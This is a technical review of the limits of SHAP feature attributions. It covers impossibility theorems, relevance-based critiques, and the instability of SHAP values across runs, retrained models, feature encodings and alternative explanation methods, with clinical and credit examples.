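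Wang and colleagues measured how often such readings are right by simulating data with known relationships, training models on them, and checking whether the explanations recovered the direction of each feature's effect and the order of importance. The explanations were often reasonable on average but varied widely, and some were badly wrong even though the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that caused errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that SHAP can suggest hypotheses but should not be used to confirm them. A researcher with only one real dataset cannot tell from the model's accuracy whether the explanations are right.

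Medical research had a problem with causal language before SHAP became popular. *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) collects several surveys of it. An automated analysis of about 38,000 observational studies in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, found direct causal language in about 32%. In another survey of 1,170 articles from leading medical and public health journals, few openly stated an aim of estimating a causal effect, but 60.3% of the discussion sections recommended some action. These surveys did not look at SHAP, but they suggest that many readers will already be inclined to take a ranked list of risk factors as a list of causes.

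Clinical papers vary in how carefully they interpret SHAP values. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits an earlier study with using SHAP to reveal a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and coronary heart disease. In toxicology, that phrase normally means that changing the dose changes the response. A SHAP plot shows how the model's output varies with the measured level, and people with high exposure may differ from others in many ways that also affect the heart.

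*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis" that draws a graph of possible causal pathways and uses SHAP to examine borderline patients. The section also warns that SHAP does not infer causality and that its results are only hypotheses. The warning is correct, but a reader who skims the headings will think that SHAP does infer causality.

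The fertility study *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* is more consistent. It predicts the chance of a live birth after assisted reproduction, and embryo quality and the woman's age are among its important features. Its discussion explains that SHAP values describe associations within the model, and that a high value for embryo quality is not evidence that improving the embryos would change the chance of a birth. The reasons it gives are that the data are observational, there may be unmeasured confounders, and several predictors are correlated.

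## What mathematical proofs say can be inferred from SHAP values

For the model $f(x)=-x$ and background data whose average is 0, the average output is also 0. At $x=-0.5$ the output is 0.5, so the SHAP value of $x$ is +0.5, even though raising $x$ lowers the output. The SHAP value is positive because below-average values of $x$ give above-average outputs in this model.

Someone who knows that the model is linear can still work out the slope by dividing the SHAP value, 0.5, by the distance from the average, −0.5, to get −1. Without that knowledge, a SHAP value of 0.5 is compatible with a slope of either sign. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a wide range of models, and attribution methods besides SHAP.

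### The impossibility theorem

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions always sum to the prediction minus the average output. It is linear if it treats the parts of an additive model separately. An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, and a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. For an additive model, the two conditions together determine every attribution:

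$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a background sample to the sample being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

The second term of the formula is an average over the whole background, so the attribution depends on what the model does far from the sample. Suppose the background consists of two samples, $x=-1$ and $x=1$. The following four models all output 0.5 at $x=-0.5$.

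| Model | Outputs at −1 and 1 | Average output | SHAP value at −0.5 | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-x$ | 1, −1 | 0 | +0.5 | output falls |
| $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.5 | output rises |
| 0.5 up to $x=0$, then $0.5-x$ | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | none |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1, 1 | 1 | −0.5 | output falls |

The first three models have the same prediction, average and SHAP value, but a small change in $x$ affects each one differently. The first and last models are identical for every $x$ up to 0, but their SHAP values have opposite signs because they differ at $x=1$.

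The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour of the model near the sample and any attribution value, the model can be continued outside that neighbourhood as a straight line whose slope produces exactly that attribution. This works because changing the slope changes the average output without changing the model near the sample. A model that rises near the sample and one that falls there can therefore share an attribution, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

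The construction needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the sample, and at least one training sample in the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the constructed ones. Linear models are too limited, which is why the slope could be recovered in the opening example. Neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, are rich enough because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

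Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user sees the SHAP values for one sample and has to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that raising a feature raises the output (the null hypothesis) and that it lowers the output (the alternative). The user may follow any rule, including one that involves chance. The rule's specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is

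$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The first two models in the table show why. Both produce the same SHAP value, so any rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule's sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both sensitivity and specificity without using the SHAP values.

The theorem implies that SHAP users cannot be sure of doing better than chance at two common tasks. One is recourse, which means finding out which way to change a feature to get a better decision. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, which should not affect the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from research on cancer trials by Liu and others, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio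 for survival. The theorem shows that the values alone could not justify this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a nonzero exact interventional value proves that the model relies on the feature. The third model in the table relies on $x$, but only above 0, so small changes in $x$ don't change its output for a patient at −0.5.

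### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result about a large class of models. It shows that every rule a user might follow fails for some models, but it does not show that training produces such models. Knowing more about the model can help, but the theorem still applies if the user knows only a limit on how fast the output can change.

The theorem also concerns only local "what if" questions, such as what a small change in a feature would do to the output. The value of +0.5 is correct as a comparison with the average output for all three models that share it. The engineers who used SHAP to notice that someone had swapped the labels of two operating rooms did not need to answer a local question, so the theorem does not undermine that use.

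Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem is confined to the worst case by studying the very simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $n$ is fixed and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ with the sign of the slope there. For example, let $n=2$, and let the background have mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The attribution is $0.25a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$, so the signs disagree whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. With $a=1$, the SHAP value is −0.75 even though raising $x$ raises the output. They proved that, in general, the signs disagree more than a quarter but less than half of the time, provided that the background average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so the problem is not limited to rich models. But real training does not choose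 $a$ at random, and the exact percentage has no significance for practice.

Their experiments with trained networks are more informative about practice. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age) and three standard image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained each network's outputs for 20 test samples. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of a sample in which one feature varied by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on each copy. For recourse, they recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature was raised than when it was lowered. For spurious features, they recorded whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. They then checked how well the attributions predicted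 these answers at 40 thresholds.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Three local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data: the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the sample), SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the sample), and LIME. They also failed in many cases, and every method was close to chance on images. The image results are weaker evidence about exact SHAP values, because the software approximated them by blocking out groups of pixels while the test concerned single pixels. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, because the SHAP values gave little indication of which way to change a feature even with ordinary datasets and small networks.

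The gradient has an advantage in these tests because it measures local change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always distinguishes sensitive from insensitive models if the changes are small enough, while SHAP can fail however small the changes are. For larger changes the gradient can also fail, because the slope at one point does not determine the model's output further away.

A more reliable method is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries $n$ random values of the feature and reports an effect only if one of them changes the output enough. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

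$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92% for a single feature. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially if several features can change together. For ten pixels that form a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would give a sensitivity of over 90%.

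They did not include this test among the methods they compared in the experiments, but they used essentially the same procedure to establish the right answers, which took 20 runs of the network per feature. Their SHAP calculations for the tabular data combined up to 500 sets of features with 100 background samples, or as many as 50,000 runs for one sample. For someone who has access to the model and wants to know the effect of changing one feature, SHAP can require more computation than this test and be less reliable.

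### Features that settle the prediction but score zero

A second line of criticism compares SHAP values with a logical analysis of which features matter. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the feature rankings from SHAP software with those from exact Shapley values, using classifiers with yes-or-no features. The two rankings almost never matched, and even the exact values often disagreed with the logical analysis.

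In that analysis, a set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction, where changing only some of the set could not alter it.

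One of their examples, put in clinical terms, is a classifier that uses test A for patients over 65 and test B for everyone else. It predicts that a patient over 65 with a negative test A and a positive test B is healthy. Age and test A are together sufficient for this prediction, so they are relevant and test B is irrelevant. If all combinations of the features are equally common, the SHAP values are −0.25 for age, −0.375 for test A and +0.125 for test B. Test B therefore has a nonzero SHAP value, although the classifier does not use it for anyone over 65.

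A feature that determines the prediction can also have a Shapley value of zero. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct a classifier with two features and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the sample $(1,1)$ the prediction is 3. Fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees this, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally common, the average output is 2.5 when neither feature is known, 3 when only $x_1$ is known and 3.5 when only $x_2$ is known. The SHAP values are

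$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(3-2.5)+(3-3.5)]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(3.5-2.5)+(3-3)]=0.5.$$

Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.5 if it is learned first and lowers it by 0.5 if it is learned second. The two changes cancel, so the only feature that matters for this prediction has a SHAP value of 0. The features are independent here, so switching between interventional and conditional SHAP would not change this value.

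This example has a weakness: it treats the class numbers as quantities. Swapping the labels 0 and 4 would only rename the classes, but the SHAP values would become 1 and −0.5. In practice, SHAP usually explains a probability or a log-odds score, so the problem doesn't arise. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) avoids it by using models that predict a number. In a regression tree with two features, the relevant feature has a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant one 0.25. In a continuous model, whose output never jumps, the values are 0 and 0.5. For models like this, the paper counts a prediction as unchanged if it moves by less than a chosen tolerance.

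These models are artificial, but similar conflicts occur in published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, Huang and Marques-Silva found that for 151 of the 768 possible combinations of feature values (19.7%), an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. The share was about 17% in a textbook tree for judging whether a melon is ripe, and ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% in five other classifiers they built from public datasets. They assumed that all combinations of feature values were equally common, so the percentages do not show how often real patients would be affected.

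### Replacing SHAP with a score based on relevance

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. Theirs is

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example with three classes, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. In the example with two tests, age and test A get 0.5 each and test B gets 0. A feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and renaming the classes doesn't change the scores.

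The new score also loses information. It is never negative, so it does not show whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. It can ignore changes that matter to a doctor. In the pneumonia classifier from the first section, an opacity alone gives a probability of 88%, and adding fever raises this to 98%. If the classifier reports pneumonia whenever the probability is above 50%, the opacity is sufficient for that result, so fever is irrelevant and scores zero.

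Checking whether a set of features is sufficient can be slow for a complex model, so nuSHAP, the tool that Létoffé and colleagues describe, can check it on a sample of inputs instead. A set passes if every input in the sample that matches the patient on those features gets the same prediction as the patient. When there are many features, few inputs will match the patient on more than a handful of them, so an insufficient set may pass because the sample contains no counterexample.

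Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap score that is 1 when the top features agree perfectly and 0 when the rankings share none. The average overlap was 0.84 on the small iris dataset and close to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially unrelated, which is an overstatement for the smallest datasets but fair for most of the larger ones. Disagreement alone does not show which tool is right, but they argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

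### Whether relevance is the right test

Huang and Marques-Silva discuss the objection that relevance and SHAP values measure different things, so a conflict between them is not an error in either. They answer that if the feature that determines a prediction scores 0 and a feature that plays no part in it gets the largest score, they cannot see what the scores could mean that would not mislead people. They also quote an influential 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get a contribution of 0.

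The examples still have a consistent interpretation. Before anyone knows the age of the patient with the two tests, a positive result on test B makes a prediction of illness more likely. The +0.125 measures this effect, averaged over the orders in which the features could become known. The zero-credit property also holds, because test B changes the value function whenever age is unknown. The word "influence" in the 2010 promise could refer to either of the two ideas.

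In a realistic case from the meningitis tree, one patient has no petechiae, the small spots that bleeding under the skin can cause. Their absence is irrelevant because the tree would make the same prediction if they were present. Yet it has a SHAP value of −0.143, while vomiting, which is relevant, has only 0.045. It still makes sense to say that the absence of petechiae lowered the score compared with the average patient, and that other features outweighed it.

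The objection therefore successfully defends the formula, but not the way people often interpret its results. A reader can be completely wrong to conclude that a feature with a value of zero did not matter, or that the feature with the largest value is the one to change, and nothing in the SHAP values shows when these conclusions are wrong.

### Additive models

SHAP values are much more useful if the model is additive, because each one is then the feature's own function minus its average, as in the formula given earlier. If a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.2 for age and a 53-year-old has 0, changing the first patient's age to 53 would raise the model's output by exactly 0.2. A plot of SHAP values against age for many patients shows the whole effect of age on the output, up to a constant.

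This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, whose proof also uses additive models, because the theorem applies when the user has the SHAP values of only one sample. In the table of four models, $-x$ and $1-\lvert x\rvert$ both have a SHAP value of 0.5 at $x=-0.5$. At $x=-0.4$ the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so a second sample is enough to show that $-x$ falls and $1-\lvert x\rvert$ rises between these points.

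Some common models are additive by design, including logistic regression on the log-odds scale and sums of trees that each split only once, but most black-box classifiers are not. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show what can go wrong with models of heart disease trained on a public dataset. In a model of 100 small trees, the SHAP values for age rose with age among one patient and the 50 most similar patients. But when they raised this patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk went down. The trend in SHAP values was misleading because age also affected the SHAP values of other features. Exercise-induced angina, for example, had SHAP values from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who all had it, so its contribution depended on other features, possibly including age.

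### Regions where SHAP values are stable

Günther and colleagues also examine a random forest in which age had a positive SHAP value for some patients and a negative one for similar patients of almost the same age. A doctor who saw only one of these values would learn little about how the model treats such patients. The analysis builds on 2025 work by Günther and others, which defined an explanation as informative if the models consistent with both it and the prediction are less able to fit random labels than the models consistent with the prediction alone. The 2026 paper reports that, by this definition, SHAP values are uninformative unless something further is known about the model.

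Local stability is one thing that can make them informative. The SHAP values of a sample $x_0$ are locally stable in a region $U$ if, for every sample $x$ in the region and every feature $j$,

$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_j.$$

Because SHAP is complete, the prediction can then vary within the region by at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d$. For models with outputs between 0 and 1, Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP values supplied with the region and the tolerances are informative if the region has a positive probability of containing a sample and this sum is less than either $f(x_0)$ or $1-f(x_0)$.

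The guarantee is weak when the tolerances are large. If the prediction is 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.2, every patient in the region has a prediction between 0.5 and 0.9. If they add up to 0.65, the theorem guarantees only that no prediction in the region is below 0.05. The proof uses only the sum of the SHAP values, so it bounds the predictions of similar patients but doesn't show what any single feature does.

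A further result does concern single features. If each SHAP value in a region depends almost entirely on its own feature, the model is close to additive there. More precisely, if the variance that remains in each SHAP value once its feature's value is known is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, some additive model approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1. An analyst can check this condition on a real model by estimating the remaining variance from the vertical scatter in a plot of SHAP values against the feature.

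Günther and colleagues put such checks into an "explanation card" that accompanies the SHAP values. For each feature, the card plots the SHAP values of the patient and the 50 most similar patients, with two dotted lines around the points. To compute the lines, the software varies the feature for each of these patients and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to estimate roughly what the model would predict at a different age. If they are far apart, the card warns against doing so.

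The lines come from rerunning the model with changed inputs, as in the test Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They would show the effect of age even without the SHAP values. The card adds a way to check whether a particular SHAP plot agrees with that effect. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors who see the card make fewer mistakes.

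## How much SHAP values change between runs, models and settings

The proofs concern exact SHAP values for one fixed model. Someone who repeats an analysis may get different values for three reasons. The software may draw a different random sample of the background data or of the feature sets. Someone may have retrained the model, so it relies on slightly different features. Or the analyst may have changed a setting, such as how the data record age. Sampling differences are estimation errors, which more computing reduces. Differences between models or settings can remain even if every SHAP value is exact, because the values then explain something different.

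### Repeating the explanation of one model

Kernel SHAP's results can vary widely between runs because of sampling. A credit model turned down an applicant, Alice, giving a probability of 0.94 that she was a bad risk. One run of Kernel SHAP ranked the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration highest. Another run, on the same model and the same data about her, ranked her savings, checking account and credit history highest. Over five runs, her existing credit lines ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. Alice is an extreme case. For a typical applicant in the same dataset, Hwang and colleagues found three features that were each in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

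They measured such changes on four tabular datasets, two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. On each they trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks: a multilayer perceptron and an FT-Transformer (a transformer adapted to tables). Each explanation used 100 background samples, a common number in SHAP tutorials. Five runs gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person. One random seed controlled the training of the model and another the choice of background samples, so they could vary either one while holding the other fixed. The second seed did not fully control which feature sets Kernel SHAP sampled, so changes between explanations of the same model can reflect differences in both the background samples and the feature sets.

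They compared two runs by the distance between the SHAP vectors and by whether the same three features ranked highest. To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random explanations. For the vectors, they spread a total importance of 0.4 randomly over the features, with 60% to 80% of it going on average to the top third, and calculated the typical distance between two draws. For the rankings, they randomly shuffled one shared order, making a new order less likely the more pairs of features it reversed. They used the lowest value from each simulation as a threshold, which is a reference point and not a significance test.

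The distance between vectors almost never exceeded its threshold for any dataset or model. The top three features changed much more often. The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds.

| Dataset | Samples | Features | Run pairs with a different top three | Run pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
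| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Small changes in SHAP values can alter the feature ranking when the values are close together. If the third and fourth features have SHAP values of 0.050 and 0.049, swapping those values changes the top three features but moves the SHAP vector by a Euclidean distance of only about 0.0014.

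The contrast between the two measures is also partly due to their thresholds. By Hwang and colleagues' formula, the distance threshold for ten features is about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used the full training data, so they were unlikely to exceed it. The threshold for the top three features is so low that replacing one of them is enough to exceed it.

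For 67.7% of applicants in Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature, a comparison that requires no threshold. Pairs of runs disagreed on this feature 42.9% of the time, and a method that selects background samples to match the training data more closely reduced that to 32.0%. The leading feature was much more stable on German Credit and Diabetes, so 42.9% is not a general error rate for SHAP. Having many features can increase disagreement. In heart arrhythmia records with 278 features, the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of run pairs and the top three in about 80%.

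Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with those of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally steadier for confident predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, their feature rankings varied more than those for uncertain predictions in several types of model. A likely reason is that only 6.7% of people in that dataset had serious payment problems. A confident prediction that someone will pay is therefore close to the average, so its SHAP values can be small and close together.

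### The size and choice of the background

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested larger backgrounds on 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital and calculated its Deep SHAP values 100 times at each background size. Going from 100 to 1,000 background patients cut the variance between repeats by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. This roughly matches the tenfold cut expected in theory, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the sample size. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many patients.

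The ranking improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues split it into quarters and measured how well two repeats agreed on which variables belonged in each, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Average agreement rose from 0.87 to 0.92. Even with 1,000 background patients, it was lowest in the second quarter, at 0.86, compared with 0.94 in the top quarter and 0.99 in the bottom one. Readers can therefore be more confident that a variable is near the top or bottom than in the exact order of the variables in between.

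Hwang and colleagues found a similar improvement on Give Me Some Credit, where raising the background from 100 to 1,600 samples reduced the share of run pairs whose top three features differed from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, the differences disappeared when they used all 313 training patients. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks with the full training data. The dataset's 16 features form 65,536 possible sets, of which Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024, and a larger background does not increase the number sampled.

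People often save computation by summarising the training data with k-means, which groups similar samples and replaces each group with its centre. Repeated runs find nearly the same centres, so the SHAP values hardly change. But a model's output at the centre of a group can differ from its average output over the group. For example, k-means with one centre reduces a background of −1, 0 and 1 to 0. If the model is $f(x)=x^2$ and a patient has $x=1$, the full background gives a SHAP value of $1-2/3=1/3$, while the centre gives $1-0=1$. Every run with the centre gives the same value of 1, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the SHAP values are close to those from the full background.

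On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP values computed with a k-means background were about three to eight times as far from the full-background values as those computed with random samples. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison. Its k-means explanations had a different top three features from the full-background ones in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. The k-means values are correct for a background of cluster centres, some of which may match no real person, but they do not explain how the applicant differs from the training population, which is usually what the analyst wants to know.

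### Retraining the model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models on a public breast cancer dataset with 30 features, changing only the random seed. They ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value over many patients, using TreeSHAP, which adds no error from sampling sets of features. Worst perimeter and worst area, two features with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 changed order in only 2%, because one was clearly more important.

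Some of this instability came from the test data, because each seed also selected different test patients. With the test patients fixed, the share of feature pairs that changed order in more than 10% of comparisons fell from 37% to 23%.

Neural networks were less stable. Among 20 networks with different random starting points, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. To find out how much of this was sampling error, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different backgrounds. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background samples, and 4% with 200. These rankings average over many patients, which reduces sampling error, so the proportions may be quite different for one patient. For individual explanations, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally caused more variation than repeating the explanation on their two small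 datasets, but less on the two large ones.

Better SHAP software cannot solve the retraining problem. Suppose training can produce two equally good models, one that relies more on perimeter and one that relies more on area. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, unless it reports a tie. Caraker and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and checked it in the proof language Lean. They showed that when features are correlated in this way, no method can rank all of them, be correct about every model and remain stable under retraining.

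### Equally accurate models with different important genes

Models trained with different settings can also be equally good. One common setting is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that reduces how much a model fits noise. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. The models covered 100 penalty strengths for each of 100 splits of the patients into training and test sets. Average accuracy was 98.4%, and the strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points.

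The strongly and weakly regularised models ranked different genes highest. In the LIME rankings, the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly regularised models, and in none for the weakly regularised ones. For the gene CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. The SHAP values also changed gradually with the penalty. Random sampling can't explain that change, because SHAP for logistic regression involves none here, and differences between patients can't either, because the patients were the same for every model within a split.

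A model's test accuracy is therefore a reason to trust its predictions, but not to think that another good model would rely on the same genes. The strongly and weakly regularised models made the same prediction about 99% of the time, and Bensmail could not recover the two groups from the models' predictions. In the extreme case of the copied feature, $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ agree on every patient but have different interventional SHAP values, both correct.

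Researchers often try to make a gene list more reliable by training models over a grid of settings and averaging their attributions. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each took ten splits, trained models with ten penalty strengths on each and reported the 50 genes with the largest average attributions. HMGCS2 was in none of the 50 lists. The grid contained few strongly regularised models, so genes with large attributions only in those models mostly had low averages.

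In 350 simulations, the penalty strength at the centre of the grid largely determined which model the averaged list resembled most, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for LIME and 0.89 for SHAP. Bensmail then compared a grid centred on strong penalties with one centred on weak penalties. After removing the genes that all the models had in common, the top ten candidates from the two grids shared only 2.4 genes on average, although the models' mean accuracy differed by 0.06 points. A laboratory following up these candidates would therefore spend most of its money on different genes depending on the grid, which papers tend to mention only as a technical detail.

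An averaged list may not describe any of the models behind it. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the list combined the genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any single model they had averaged. The problem was more severe when Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and retrained it on 20 resamples of 915 tumours. Two retrained models typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes by SHAP value. The averaged list shared 23 of its 50 genes with the closest model, and none of its genes was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

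Each of these models had different test patients, so Bensmail checked whether the patients caused the disagreement. When one model was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients, the top-50 lists had an overlap of 0.89, where 1 means identical. The overlap was only 0.11 for two models explained on the same 40 patients, so nearly all the disagreement came from the models. Unlike the logistic regressions, these models were not equally accurate, but the averaged list would not have shown how little they agreed.

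### Recording a feature differently

An analyst can also change SHAP values without retraining the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained an XGBoost model of income first with people's exact ages, then with ages grouped into 12 equal-width ranges, each represented by its median age. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. Merging racial categories, such as White and Asian, could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

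In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether such changes are larger than the noise from rerunning the software. Patel kept a random forest fixed and grouped 120 people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 ranges, using two ways of drawing the ranges. Across these groupings, the median change in age's SHAP value was between 2.4 and 59 times the noise, while the model's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. The rankings were much more stable than the values, and in a typical case the top three did not change. Age falling from first to fifth may therefore be unusual, although the two experiments used different models and data.

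Patel also proved that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping ages this way is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of the grouped age against a background of grouped ages. If the software treats a woman of 30 as 29.2, it correctly explains the prediction for someone aged 29.2, but misleads readers who assume it used her real age. Models built to hide their reliance on a feature from explainers such as SHAP are a separate danger.

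### SHAP compared with other methods

Analysts who distrust a SHAP explanation often try a second method. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen those methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods. How much the methods disagreed depended heavily on the data. For a neural network that classified news articles, Kernel SHAP's word rankings had correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the other methods' rankings. On photographs divided into patches, Kernel SHAP and LIME had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. In a dataset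 with only seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants.

More sampling would not have removed these differences, because Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. The methods measure different things. Suppose a model computes $2x_1+x_2$, and a patient is 0.1 above average on $x_1$ and 3 above average on $x_2$. The gradient gives 2 and 1, which ranks $x_1$ first. SHAP multiplies each weight by the distance from the average and gives 0.2 and 3, which ranks $x_2$ first. Both rankings are correct, but a reader who sees only two lists of "important features" cannot tell why they differ.

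When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations from different methods, in 86% of responses the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, which may reflect its popularity more than its accuracy.

SHAP is more stable than some alternatives. In Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP between repeats. Caraker and colleagues found that, after retraining, 41% of feature pairs were unstable with TreeSHAP, compared with 91% with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. However, a more stable explanation can still be less appropriate, as k-means backgrounds show.

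### Remedies and their costs

TreeSHAP is the remedy for sampling error that takes the least computation, but it only works for tree models. Its values stay the same as long as the model and background data do. Kernel SHAP can also avoid sampling feature sets when there are ten features or fewer, since there are at most 1,024 sets to evaluate. Switching to conditional SHAP does not eliminate differences between runs. For the neural networks on the diabetes data, the leading feature differed in 5% to 6% of run pairs with conditional SHAP, compared with 7% to 9% with interventional SHAP.

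Computing time increases in proportion to the size of the background sample. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a run with 100 background samples and using that time to estimate the largest practical size. If the results still vary, Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs together, with the median and range of each feature's SHAP value, the range of its rank and how often it was in the top three. Repeating the calculation is also useful when clustering SHAP vectors, since a patient may change cluster between runs.

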